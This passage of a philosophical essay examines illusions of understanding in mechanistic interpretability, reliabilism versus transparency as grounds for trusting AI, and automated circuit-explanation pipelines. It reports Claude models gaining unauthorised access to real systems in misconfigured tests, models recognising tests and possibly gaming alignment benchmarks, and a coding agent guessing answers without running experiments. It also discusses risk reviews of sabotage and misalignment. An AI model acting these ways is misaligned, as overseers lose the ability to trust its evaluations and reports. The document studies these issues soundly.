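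Circuit researchers prune a graph, group its features and label the groups until the diagram is clear. Some of that clarity comes from the editing, even if nobody intends it to, and a reader can't tell how much.

Ylikoski lists four causes that Keil has suggested for the illusion of explanatory depth, and all of them could affect people who read circuit diagrams:

- People mistake what they can see in front of them for what they know. A reader with the diagram open may be unable to reconstruct it afterwards.
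- Insight into what a unit does can feel like insight into how it does it. "Say DA" describes the role of a supernode and leaves its workings out.
- It is often unclear what a finished explanation would look like, which makes it hard to judge how far one has got.
- People rarely have to produce explanations. Most readers of a circuit study never have to explain the circuit to anyone.

In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) describe nine overlapping illusions among scientists and argue that models which predict well tend to magnify them. A correct answer can come with a faulty explanation. In the 1690s someone asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer, but his explanation of why it was right would have given wrong answers to slight variants of the problem. A replacement model that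 matches a network's output can similarly mislead people about how the network works.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, extend the worry to scientists who use AI tools. They expect these scientists to overestimate how deeply they understand a subject. They also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those their tools can test, and an illusion of objectivity, in which scientists forget that a tool has a built-in standpoint.

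Exploratory breadth seems the most relevant of these to circuits. Someone who works only with graphs that hold attention fixed will tend to think of explanations that run through the MLPs. Language models now also label and group features, so a researcher may receive a finished explanation without considering any alternatives.

### Labels that fit the examples

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that naming a neuron based on the texts that activate it most can be misleading. They studied BERT, a language model widely used at the time. In one collection of texts, the sentences that most activated a given neuron often had an obvious theme. In another collection, the same neuron's top sentences had a different, equally obvious theme, so anyone who looked at only one collection would have been confident in a wrong interpretation.

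As a result about BERT's neurons, the finding is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers later turned to sparse features, partly because they wanted units that mean the same thing wherever they are active. But they kept naming units from examples, and the method still had the same weakness. Adam Pearce, one of the BERT researchers, was later a core contributor to circuit tracing, where the team made a very similar mistake.

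Ameisen and colleagues had concluded from ordinary text that the 6 + 9 feature stood for any sum ending in 5. Sums such as 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and 6 + 9 all end in 5, so every example on which the feature was active fit this incorrect label.

The operand plot of all 10,000 sums shows how wrong the label was. Of these sums, 1,000 end in 5, but only 200 of those add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The label would therefore lead a reader to expect activity on 800 sums where the feature should be inactive, such as 27 + 48. More examples of numbers ending in 6 and 9 would only have increased the researchers' confidence in the label, so they needed to look at sums that end in 5 but combine other final digits.

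### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding features, to untrained language models with random weights. An automatic procedure that writes and tests descriptions of features rated the ones from these models about as interpretable as those from trained models, across different layers and model sizes.

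Even a network with random weights can easily have a feature that responds to one particular word, because its activations depend on the words it receives. The label on such a feature may be entirely accurate. The illusion comes from concluding that the network learned the concept or uses it for something.

The result undermines interpretability scores as evidence of what a network learned in training. It is a weaker objection to a circuit for a successful behaviour, because a random network can't reliably add 36 and 59 and so has no correct behaviour to explain. The objection is stronger for individual nodes, since a feature for the word "Digital" might turn up in a random network too. Only the feature's effects on later features would show that the trained model uses it to write an acronym.

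### Changes that wake a dormant pathway

Interventions can also create illusions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda (2023), describes one that affects a technique in which researchers run a model on one sentence but replace part of its activation with the same part from a run on another sentence. If the output changes accordingly, the researchers conclude that this part carries the information that differs between the sentences.

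To see the problem, imagine an activation made of only two numbers. The first records which of two names is the right answer, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in practice, although later layers would respond if it changed. The activation is (−1, 0) on one sentence and (1, 0) on the other. A researcher now copies over only the component along the diagonal direction, in which both numbers increase together. This adds 1 to each number:

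(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, a value it had on neither sentence. This activates a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't normally use, and the output changes. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to choose the name. Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in real models, including in the task of naming Mary and not John.

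Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this in 2024. They argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations could count as illusions under this definition, and that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* highlights another part of their reply, that the disputed explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. It considers the debate resolved once both sides make their goals clear.

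That resolution is enough for someone who only wants to control the model, but explaining how the model normally produces its answer also requires finding out whether the pathway was active before the intervention.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

A circuit can pass its tests even when many other circuits would pass them too. Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks so that they could check every possibility. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Or it could check whether the first is on without the second, and whether the second is on without the first. These rules always give the same answers, but they use different intermediate steps.

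The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 that did so perfectly. For each one, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

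They also worked in the other direction, starting with only two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could correspond to each intermediate step. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the equivalent change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though Méloux and colleagues searched only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the smallest circuit still didn't single out one explanation, and the researchers doubt that a single extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different one.

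There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Two of the circuits may differ by a single connection, so the count overstates the number of substantially different explanations. A part of the network that can compute XOR on its own may not be what produces the full network's answer. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so the tests rule out very few explanations. When the team trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. A language model has to do far more, which may constrain its explanations much more tightly.

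Still, the problem persisted in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, whose last layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models to show why.

The study also explains how the feeling of understanding can persist after careful testing. A researcher who had found only one of the 85 circuits would have a tidy diagram with a perfect score and no reason to suspect that the other 84 existed.

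### Checks that separate insight from illusion

Writing predictions down in advance guards against hindsight bias. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. The best predictions would be surprising without the explanation. For example, the bracket circuit in the weight-sparse model led researchers to expect mistakes on long lists, which they then found. Ameisen and colleagues describe their perturbation results as "generally qualitatively consistent" with their graphs. This agreement would be more persuasive if they had decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

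A correct prediction supports an explanation only over rivals that predict something else. All 85 XOR circuits give the same outputs, so researchers can't choose between them by testing outputs. They have to look for cases where rival explanations predict different results, such as 27 + 48 for the two labels of the addition feature. Testing such a case can rule out a false explanation with fairly little effort, but it can't show that the remaining one is true, because people can test only the rivals they have thought of. Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit only because their network was so small.

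A network with random weights can serve as a control group for a method that finds features in trained networks. Grimm imagines someone who gives a new remedy to 100 people with colds and finds that they all recover within a week. The remedy seems to work, even though people who take nothing recover just as quickly. Similarly, if a method finds equally convincing features in a random network, its successes on a trained network are weak evidence of learning. If it doesn't, the features probably reflect something that training produced, though their labels could still be wrong.

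Researchers could use the same idea to test the people who read the graphs. Trout suggests telling a colleague the opposite of what a psychology experiment found, for example that a person in need is more likely to get help when more people are present. The colleague will often say that the result was obvious and explain why. Researchers could similarly mix real attribution graphs with altered ones whose edges point to the wrong features. If specialists found both kinds equally convincing, their satisfaction with the real graphs would not be evidence that those graphs are correct.

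When researchers report their failures, readers can see how selectively the published examples were chosen. Lindsey and colleagues usefully acknowledge that only about a quarter of their prompts gave satisfying insight. But "satisfying" partly describes how the researchers felt, so the figure doesn't measure how often they were right. It would be more informative alongside the share of those insights that later passed a test and the share of altered graphs that people also found satisfying.

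Readers can use Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to check their understanding without access to the network. They close the diagram, write down step by step how the model gets from the prompt to its answer, and then rate their understanding again. This can reveal gaps, but a reader who has thoroughly learned a false circuit would still pass.

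## Computational reliabilism and mechanistic transparency as grounds for trust

Someone who has checked a circuit thoroughly may still wonder whether to trust the network's next answer. Understanding the network might help, but people also trust calculators and blood tests they can't explain. Philosophers disagree about what makes such trust reasonable, including whether anyone has to look inside the system.

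*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliable, whether or not anyone knows how it works. The rival view is that they are justified in believing the output if someone has shown how the system produced it.

Computational reliabilism and mechanistic transparency are, strictly speaking, views about reliance rather than trust. Durán and Pozzi (2025) explain in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* that many philosophers take trust to be reliance plus something more, such as an expectation of goodwill. For example, we feel betrayed when a friend reveals a secret, but not when a light bulb fails.

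### Two definitions of justified belief

Durán's definition of justification by transparency has two conditions. Someone must have shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached the output, and the believer must have reasons to think the algorithm took that path.

On the reliabilist definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time. Its makers must also have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of reliability indicators, which are methods, measurements, practices and kinds of expertise that give grounds for relying on the algorithm. Durán follows Elgin in using "true" to mean good enough for the purpose at hand.

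Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku tells someone that 36 + 59 is 95, and they can't check the sum. If trust rests on mechanistic transparency, they are justified in believing the answer if they have seen the attribution graph and have good reason to think it faithful. According to computational reliabilism, they are justified if Haiku has a well-established ability to add two-digit numbers. The graph seems to be the weaker ground. The method it shows works only if Haiku's rough estimate of the sum is close enough, and the easiest way to find out how often it is would be to test Haiku on many sums.

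Durán treats reliability as a propensity, a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. He does so because a good record isn't enough for reliability. For example, a clock stopped at ten past four would have a perfect record if people happened to consult it only at that time, but it wouldn't be reliable.

### From simulations to machine learning

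Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism in 2018 for computer simulations. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people. If he is right, and scientists must survey every step before they believe a result, they can hardly believe any simulation. Durán and Formanek compare this problem to one in mathematics, where nobody can check every whole number, yet mathematicians establish truths about all of them with methods such as induction. Scientists need methods that do a similar job for simulations, and since they can't survey the simulation itself, these methods have to come from outside it.

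They started from process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, such as good eyesight in daylight. They named four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the view to medicine and explained these sources further. Verification compares a program's solutions with known solutions, and validation compares its results with experimental data. Robustness analysis tests whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor idealisation.

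The 2026 chapter extends the view to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three kinds. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, data handling, choice of architecture and treatment of errors. Such indicators can also count against a system, as with Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. It had poorly tested software, cryptic error messages and no backup safety mechanism.

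The second kind is scientific practice, or how far a system builds on established concepts, theories and expertise. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that used a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs to help researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a second system that proposes the same drug by analyzing data without any of this knowledge. Researchers would be justified in believing the second system only after connecting its proposal to what they knew about the disease and testing the drug in clinical trials.

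The third kind consists of the social processes by which a community accepts or rejects a system and its outputs, such as debate, testing and replication. After the announcement about baricitinib, other doctors warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses, including herpes. The team largely agreed and became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. The debate therefore changed the cases in which doctors could rely on the proposal.

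Durán holds that good technical performance is necessary but even the first two kinds of indicator together are not sufficient. The chapter leaves open how to weigh the indicators and what to do when they conflict, as Durán acknowledges. This is a real gap, because the definition doesn't settle whether someone with excellent test results, weak theory and divided experts has grounds for trust.

### Identifying criminals from photographs

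Durán contrasts the two views using a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang described in 2016. They used more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network sorted the photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth.

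Durán reports that the network was right about 95% of the time. The underlying figure, 0.954, is an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the network gives the criminal's photograph the higher score when we pick one photograph at random from each group. This is different from the share of photographs that the network labels correctly, but it does show that the network did far better than guessing.

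Wu and Zhang also checked that the network hadn't just memorised the photographs. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. So the real labels correlated with some pattern in the photographs, but the test can't show that the pattern has anything to do with crime.

Durán thinks the network's accuracy doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal. Researchers can raise accuracy by choosing their data and settings carefully, and Ptolemy's astronomy predicted well despite being wrong. More importantly, what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's two categories have no connection to criminology or psychology. Wu and Zhang nevertheless announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

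Durán doesn't think the network's inner workings justify believing its output either. Suppose someone shows exactly how the curve of a man's mouth raised his score. This explanation meets both conditions of the transparency definition, so if transparency justified belief, it would justify believing that the man is a criminal, which is absurd. Durán adds that it is circular to justify an output by the functions that produced it.

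The charge of circularity conflates the network's accuracy with its inner functions. Durán says that Wu and Zhang rely on the inner functions when they appeal to the network's accuracy, but they calculated accuracy by comparing outputs with labels. That comparison measures technical performance, which is Durán's own first kind of reliability indicator. The example therefore shows at least as clearly that a reliability indicator can mislead people when used alone.

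A transparency theorist can also answer the charge of absurdity, because the theorist need not hold that every path to an output justifies belief in it. A patient who learns that a doctor reached a diagnosis by reading tea leaves has a reason to reject the diagnosis. The theorist can add a third condition, that the path must be a good way of reaching the truth. Durán comes close to granting this in a footnote, where he suggests that a defender of explanation tools could object that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant to crime.

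For example, suppose a circuit showed that the network responded mainly to whether people were smiling. People might smile less in police photographs, whether or not they have committed a crime. A reader of the circuit would then know why the network scored so well and why nobody should believe its classifications. But to conclude this, the reader needs some knowledge of crime and photography that the circuit doesn't contain. Durán is therefore right that inner workings alone can't justify believing the classifier, though they can give people a good reason to stop believing it.

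The example is also a problem for reliabilism. If the network picked out criminals most of the time in every population, it would meet the first half of Durán's definition, however little criminology it contained. To exclude it, Durán needs the second half, about indicators, and must then explain why missing theory matters when the outputs are true. The best answer is probably that theory helps us judge whether the network's success will extend to people outside the sample.

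### Arguments for relying without looking inside

One argument for reliabilism comes from medical practice. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors use MRI scanners whose inner workings they can't fully explain, and that we still hold doctors responsible for how they use the scanners. They also mention a few studies in which patients' reasons for accepting medical AI included its reliability, doctors' training and doctors' continued involvement.

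The comparison with MRI is weaker than it looks, since physicists and engineers understand the scanners, while nobody can explain most of what a large network does. Aspirin is a better example. Doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they were surely justified in believing it worked.

Durán and Jongsma don't conclude that doctors should simply do what a reliable system recommends. Suppose a system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the prediction and put safety first. Choosing between these options takes further judgement, which neither the system's reliability nor a circuit explanation can provide.

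Another argument is that explanation tools lead to a regress. Suppose a network classifies skin cancers, and a second program explains its answers by citing the size, shape and colour of a mole. Durán and Jongsma ask why a doctor should believe the second program. It may ignore important variables, and it is typically as opaque as the first. A third program could explain the second, but the same question would arise about the third.

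Durán and Pozzi see two ways to stop the regress. People could take some tool on faith, or they could continue until they reach one simple enough to survey and audit. The second option would require a long chain of tools, which would defeat the purpose, and people would have to show that each tool passes its justification on to the next.

Circuit tracing is an obvious target for this argument, since researchers explained Haiku with a transcoder that nobody can survey. But they can stop in a third way, by testing the explanation on the original network, as they did when they swapped Haiku's "Texas" features for "California" ones. The result would be evidence of an intermediate step no matter how they came up with the idea. This reply does concede something to Durán, because it means that researchers have good reason to trust their tool only if its explanations tend to pass such tests, and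 that reason is a reliabilist one.

Reliabilists have a similar problem. Durán and Pozzi count it as an advantage that reliability indicators don't depend on a second algorithm, but, unlike a clinical trial, the evidence about large language models often does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed, so anyone who relies on the result is trusting one opaque system's judgement of others.

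### Where a good record runs out

A system that is reliable in one place may be unreliable in another. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán accepts that algorithms may be only locally reliable. But people then have to decide whether a new case falls within the range where the algorithm is reliable before they can know whether to believe its output.

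This matters even when a system's accuracy stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a face classifier correctly labels 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else. In a sample like Wu and Zhang's, where about 39% of the people were criminals by their definition, about 92% of those it flagged would be criminals. In a town where only 1% are criminals, the figure drops to about 16%:

0.01 × 0.95 ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

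A different objection, from Humphreys, is that some errors are so egregious that we should stop regarding an algorithm as reliable even if it rarely makes them. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a system that usually agrees with oncologists but declares one patient with cancer healthy. The system is still reliable by the reliabilist definition. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) tries to answer this objection.

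Durán replies by adding conditions designed to prevent such errors. This is sensible, since a system that is usually right can still be too dangerous to use. But people then need evidence that the conditions work, and rare errors seldom show up in tests. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

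The Anthropic incidents show how much a failure rate depends on what people count. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three serious incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. In the much larger search, it found the same four incidents and no others like them, or about one in 120 million. This rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the larger search included so many transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely.

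In all four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The higher rate is probably the better guide to what Claude might do with real access.

A language model, unlike a thermometer, may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

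Durán can say that a model which behaves well only under test was never reliable, because reliability is a propensity. That is correct, but it doesn't help anyone deciding whether to rely on the model, since its test results would look excellent. Durán and Pozzi call a related problem the "tyranny of the few". People rarely have all the relevant indicators, so the few they do have can influence them too much.

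### Circuit findings as one indicator among others

In 2021, Durán and Jongsma proposed adding transparency to the reliability indicators. They called transparency "necessary, although not sufficient", but left open how the two would work together. "Necessary" is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere in the paper that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency. If transparency were necessary, their regress argument would also count against reliabilism. The 2026 chapter presents reliabilism as an alternative to transparency and doesn't include transparency among its three kinds of indicator.

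The mixed position is more plausible without that word. Circuit findings can then strengthen or weaken the case for relying on a system, and people can still rely on some systems without them. For instance, researchers who studied the bracket circuit in a weight-sparse model expected the model to make mistakes on long lists. Someone who had tested only short lists would have seen good results and had no warning that they wouldn't hold for longer ones.

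One of Durán's own examples supports this position. A system for predicting pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the different care these patients received. A doctor who gave them less care because of it could have endangered them. Durán uses the case to show that accuracy and expert knowledge aren't enough without the judgement of the people who use a system. But someone had to notice the pattern first, and the researchers reported it in a paper on intelligible models, which people can read directly.

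Evidence from inside a network is most useful when it fails for different reasons than behavioural tests do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of models have a hidden fault. Sound models always pass the behavioural tests, and faulty models pass 80% of the time because they can detect that they are being tested. A model that passes then has about an 8% chance of being faulty. If researchers also inspect its internals with a method that misses half of the remaining faults and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4%. But if the method misses every fault the tests missed, the chance stays at 8%.

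Researchers can estimate how many faults a method misses by planting faults in models and having colleagues who don't know about them use the method to look for problems. The mixed position therefore needs reliabilism to justify trust in both the network and the tool that explains it. Circuit tracing isn't yet a strong indicator by this standard, because an attribution graph covers a single prompt and most prompts gave researchers no satisfying insight. Failing to find a fault this way is weak evidence that the network has none.

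### What METR's agreement rested on

Companies and evaluators now have to make such judgements about the belief that a whole model won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that this was an increase from "very low" in the previous report.

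In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

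Evidence from inside the models can therefore have played at most a secondary part in METR's agreement. It isn't prominent in the outline of Anthropic's argument either. Anthropic argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, citing its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the particular training it used, and an alignment assessment. None of these is specifically about the models' internal workings, although an alignment assessment may include evidence about them. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

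Limited capability can be a reason to expect that a model won't cause harm, but it differs from transparency and reliability because it doesn't require trusting the model. A bank can leave a toddler alone with a locked safe because the toddler can't open it. Limited capability becomes a weaker reason as models become more capable, and evaluators will then need better evidence about how the models are disposed to behave.

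METR's earlier reviews also relied heavily on evidence from outside the models. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) based its agreement on experience with previous models and on limited capabilities. In March 2026, METR agreed with a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model had been in public use for several weeks without major incidents (METR, 2026). That August, Anthropic found the fourth cybersecurity incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of the same model. The incident happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use, but it shows that the absence of known incidents depends partly on how hard people have looked for them.

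An outside review is itself one of Durán's social indicators, but this one was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In the baricitinib debate, by contrast, other doctors could publish their objections without asking the team that had proposed the drug. Readers of the public risk report also had less evidence than METR did. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

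## Collective and tool-extended understanding

Software has made it harder to say who understands a network, which is a separate question from whether to rely on it. Some pipelines now find the circuit, sort its parts into groups and have a language model label them, so people may read only a summary. Barez and colleagues point out that this kind of work assumes manual analysis is the bottleneck, which is probably true for producing explanations. But if nobody works through the explanations, it is unclear whether the network is understood by the people who read the summary, the team as a whole, the team together with its software, or the software itself.

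### From a prompt to a labelled circuit

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) presents a pipeline that does nearly all of this work without people. The pipeline builds circuits from MLP neurons, and most of the experiments use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model.

The pipeline first adds up the logits of the five most probable next tokens and calculates how much each neuron contributed to this total:

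contribution = activation × change in the total per unit of activation

It drops neurons that contribute less than 0.5% of the total. For each remaining neuron, it computes an attribution profile that lists how much of the neuron's activation came from each token of the prompt and how much the neuron added to the score of each candidate answer. Researchers usually interpret a neuron from the text immediately around the token where it is active. The profiles cover the whole prompt instead, because Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

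The next step groups neurons with similar profiles. The pipeline compares the two neurons' input lists and output lists separately, counts any negative similarity as 0, and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity ÷ (input similarity + output similarity)

For example, neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.3 would have a combined similarity of 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6. If two neurons push the answer in opposite directions, their combined similarity is 0, however similar their inputs are. This helps to avoid groups whose members cancel each other out. With 64 groups, practically no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs under a standard clustering method. People still choose the number of groups.

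Finally, a language model reads prompts in which the tokens that matter to a group are marked, and writes a description. A second model is given only the description and the unmarked prompts, and predicts how much each token matters to the group. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values. The pipeline describes the group's effects on the answer in a similar way, and another model condenses both descriptions into a short label, such as "Dallas Texas".

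Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with human ones on eight groups that people had assembled by hand from a circuit that names the capital of the state containing Dallas. For the inputs, an expert's descriptions scored 0.779 on average and the models' scored 0.774. For the effects on the answer, the expert's scored 0.648 and the models' scored 0.812.

The comparison favors the models because their figures are for the best of 20 attempts, selected by the same score that the comparison reports. A language model also does the scoring, so a high score shows that a description is useful to another model, but it may not be useful to a person.

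Interventions on the network are better evidence, and two of them gave results that fit the labels. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers switched off the "Dallas Texas" group, this fell to 52.7% and the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. When they switched off the group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" instead.

### Five pills

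Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to study a fault in Llama, which sometimes recommends taking five pills at once. In the prompt, a user in a hurry has five pills left over from breakfast, has forgotten which to take next, and calls the model's earlier advice ridiculous. The researchers traced about 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then switched off one group at a time, or doubled its activity, on the original prompt and had a language model judge 50 replies for each change. Without any change, 28% of the replies were harmful.

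| Label of the group | Harmful replies with the group off | Harmful replies with its activity doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

From the first label, a reader would correctly predict that switching off the group makes the advice worse, because the label describes a safety mechanism. The last two labels are misleading. With "medication safety deflection" switched off, none of the 50 replies was harmful or incoherent, although the label suggests the model would become more dangerous. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful advice, although the label suggests the rate would fall.

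Although the intervention contradicts the safety label, the label had some basis. Across the variants, the model gave harmful advice less often on prompts where "medication safety deflection" had more influence (a correlation of −0.57).

### Agents that run their own experiments

ADAG follows a fixed sequence of steps, while other systems let a language model decide what to investigate. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent that observes one part of a circuit, proposes a role for it, writes code to test the proposal, and tries again if the test fails. They ran it on 84 small circuits with 163 parts, in networks trained to carry out known programs, so they knew the true role of each part.

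The agent assigned the wrong one of five possible roles to between 21% and 33% of the parts, depending on which of four models it used. It misdescribed the overall task in between 17% and 75% of the circuits. The researchers also tested three of the models on a ten-part circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged 8 descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully correct, 6 by GPT-5.4 and only 1 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini had been the best at describing tasks in the artificial circuits, so success on those was a poor guide to success on this real one. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

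Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the artificial circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without telling it how to proceed. It identified the task as often as their own system did. However, it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in 4 it guessed the task from examples without ever loading the network. A reader of the final reports would have had trouble telling which ones were based on experiments.

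Human labels are not a perfect standard either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of six published circuits by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 with those by experts. Experts had called one attention head a "previous token head", but in a sample of 150 texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Claude could also recite the indirect-object circuit from memory, including the head numbers. Memory can't explain all of its success on that circuit, because its accuracy fell when the researchers scrambled the experimental results heavily enough.

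### A fault in a 500-node circuit

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot sometimes tells customers who have missed a dose to take two at once. A pipeline finds the 500-node circuit behind this advice and correctly summarizes it as a dozen labelled groups. Nobody on the team can follow all 500 nodes, but they use the summary to predict that the fault will appear when customers say they are in a hurry, and tests confirm this. The team then weakens one group, and the bad advice stops while other answers stay the same.

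Researchers can already do something close to this, except that they can't guarantee the account is correct. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* handles graphs of about 585 features for roughly 60 cents per graph. On 15 test graphs, it sorted an average of 208 features into about eight groups and left the rest out. When the pipeline grouped only the 50 most influential features, a language model could pick a group's member out of ten descriptions 81% of the time, compared with 67% for groups that people had made.

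Alison Hills's standard for understanding requires people to be able to use an explanation themselves. By that standard, a manager who reads that "group 7 caused the fault" gains knowledge at most. Similarly, a child who hears that faulty wiring caused a fire may know why the house burned down without knowing how wiring could do that. An engineer who can explain that signs of haste weaken the chatbot's check on doses, and can say what it would tell an unhurried customer, understands why it gives the bad advice. But neither the manager nor the engineer understands how the 500 nodes produce that advice.

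Philosophers disagree about whether testimony can ever convey understanding as well as knowledge. Kenneth Boyd argues that it can when the subject is easy enough. That might be true of the sentence about haste, but probably not of a description of 500 nodes.

A defender of the individual view can say that understanding the summary is enough, since physicists understand why a heated gas presses harder on its container without following any single molecule. The comparison is fair up to a point, but kinetic theory also explains why physicists can ignore the single molecules, whereas the engineer has to trust that the details the pipeline left out don't matter.

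In 1985 John Hardwig drew attention to research that no single team member can fully vouch for. Koskinen (2023) explains in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that either only the group knows the result of such research, or individuals know it even though trust in their colleagues replaces part of their justification.

Hardwig's argument concerns knowledge, and the claim that a group can understand goes a step further. Boyd distinguishes two views of group understanding. On the first, a group understands only if most or all of its members do, while on the second, the group's understanding doesn't depend solely on theirs. Sven Delarivière defends treating some groups as agents with understanding of their own.

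The second view is plausible if ten people each study 50 of the 500 nodes and then work out together how their parts connect. The group could answer questions about the whole circuit that no member could answer alone. In the pharmacy case, nobody has studied the nodes. The team may still understand the fault better than any member does, because the pharmacist knows which doses are dangerous and the engineer knows what the groups of nodes do. But the team's understanding of the circuit, like the engineer's, is limited to the summary.

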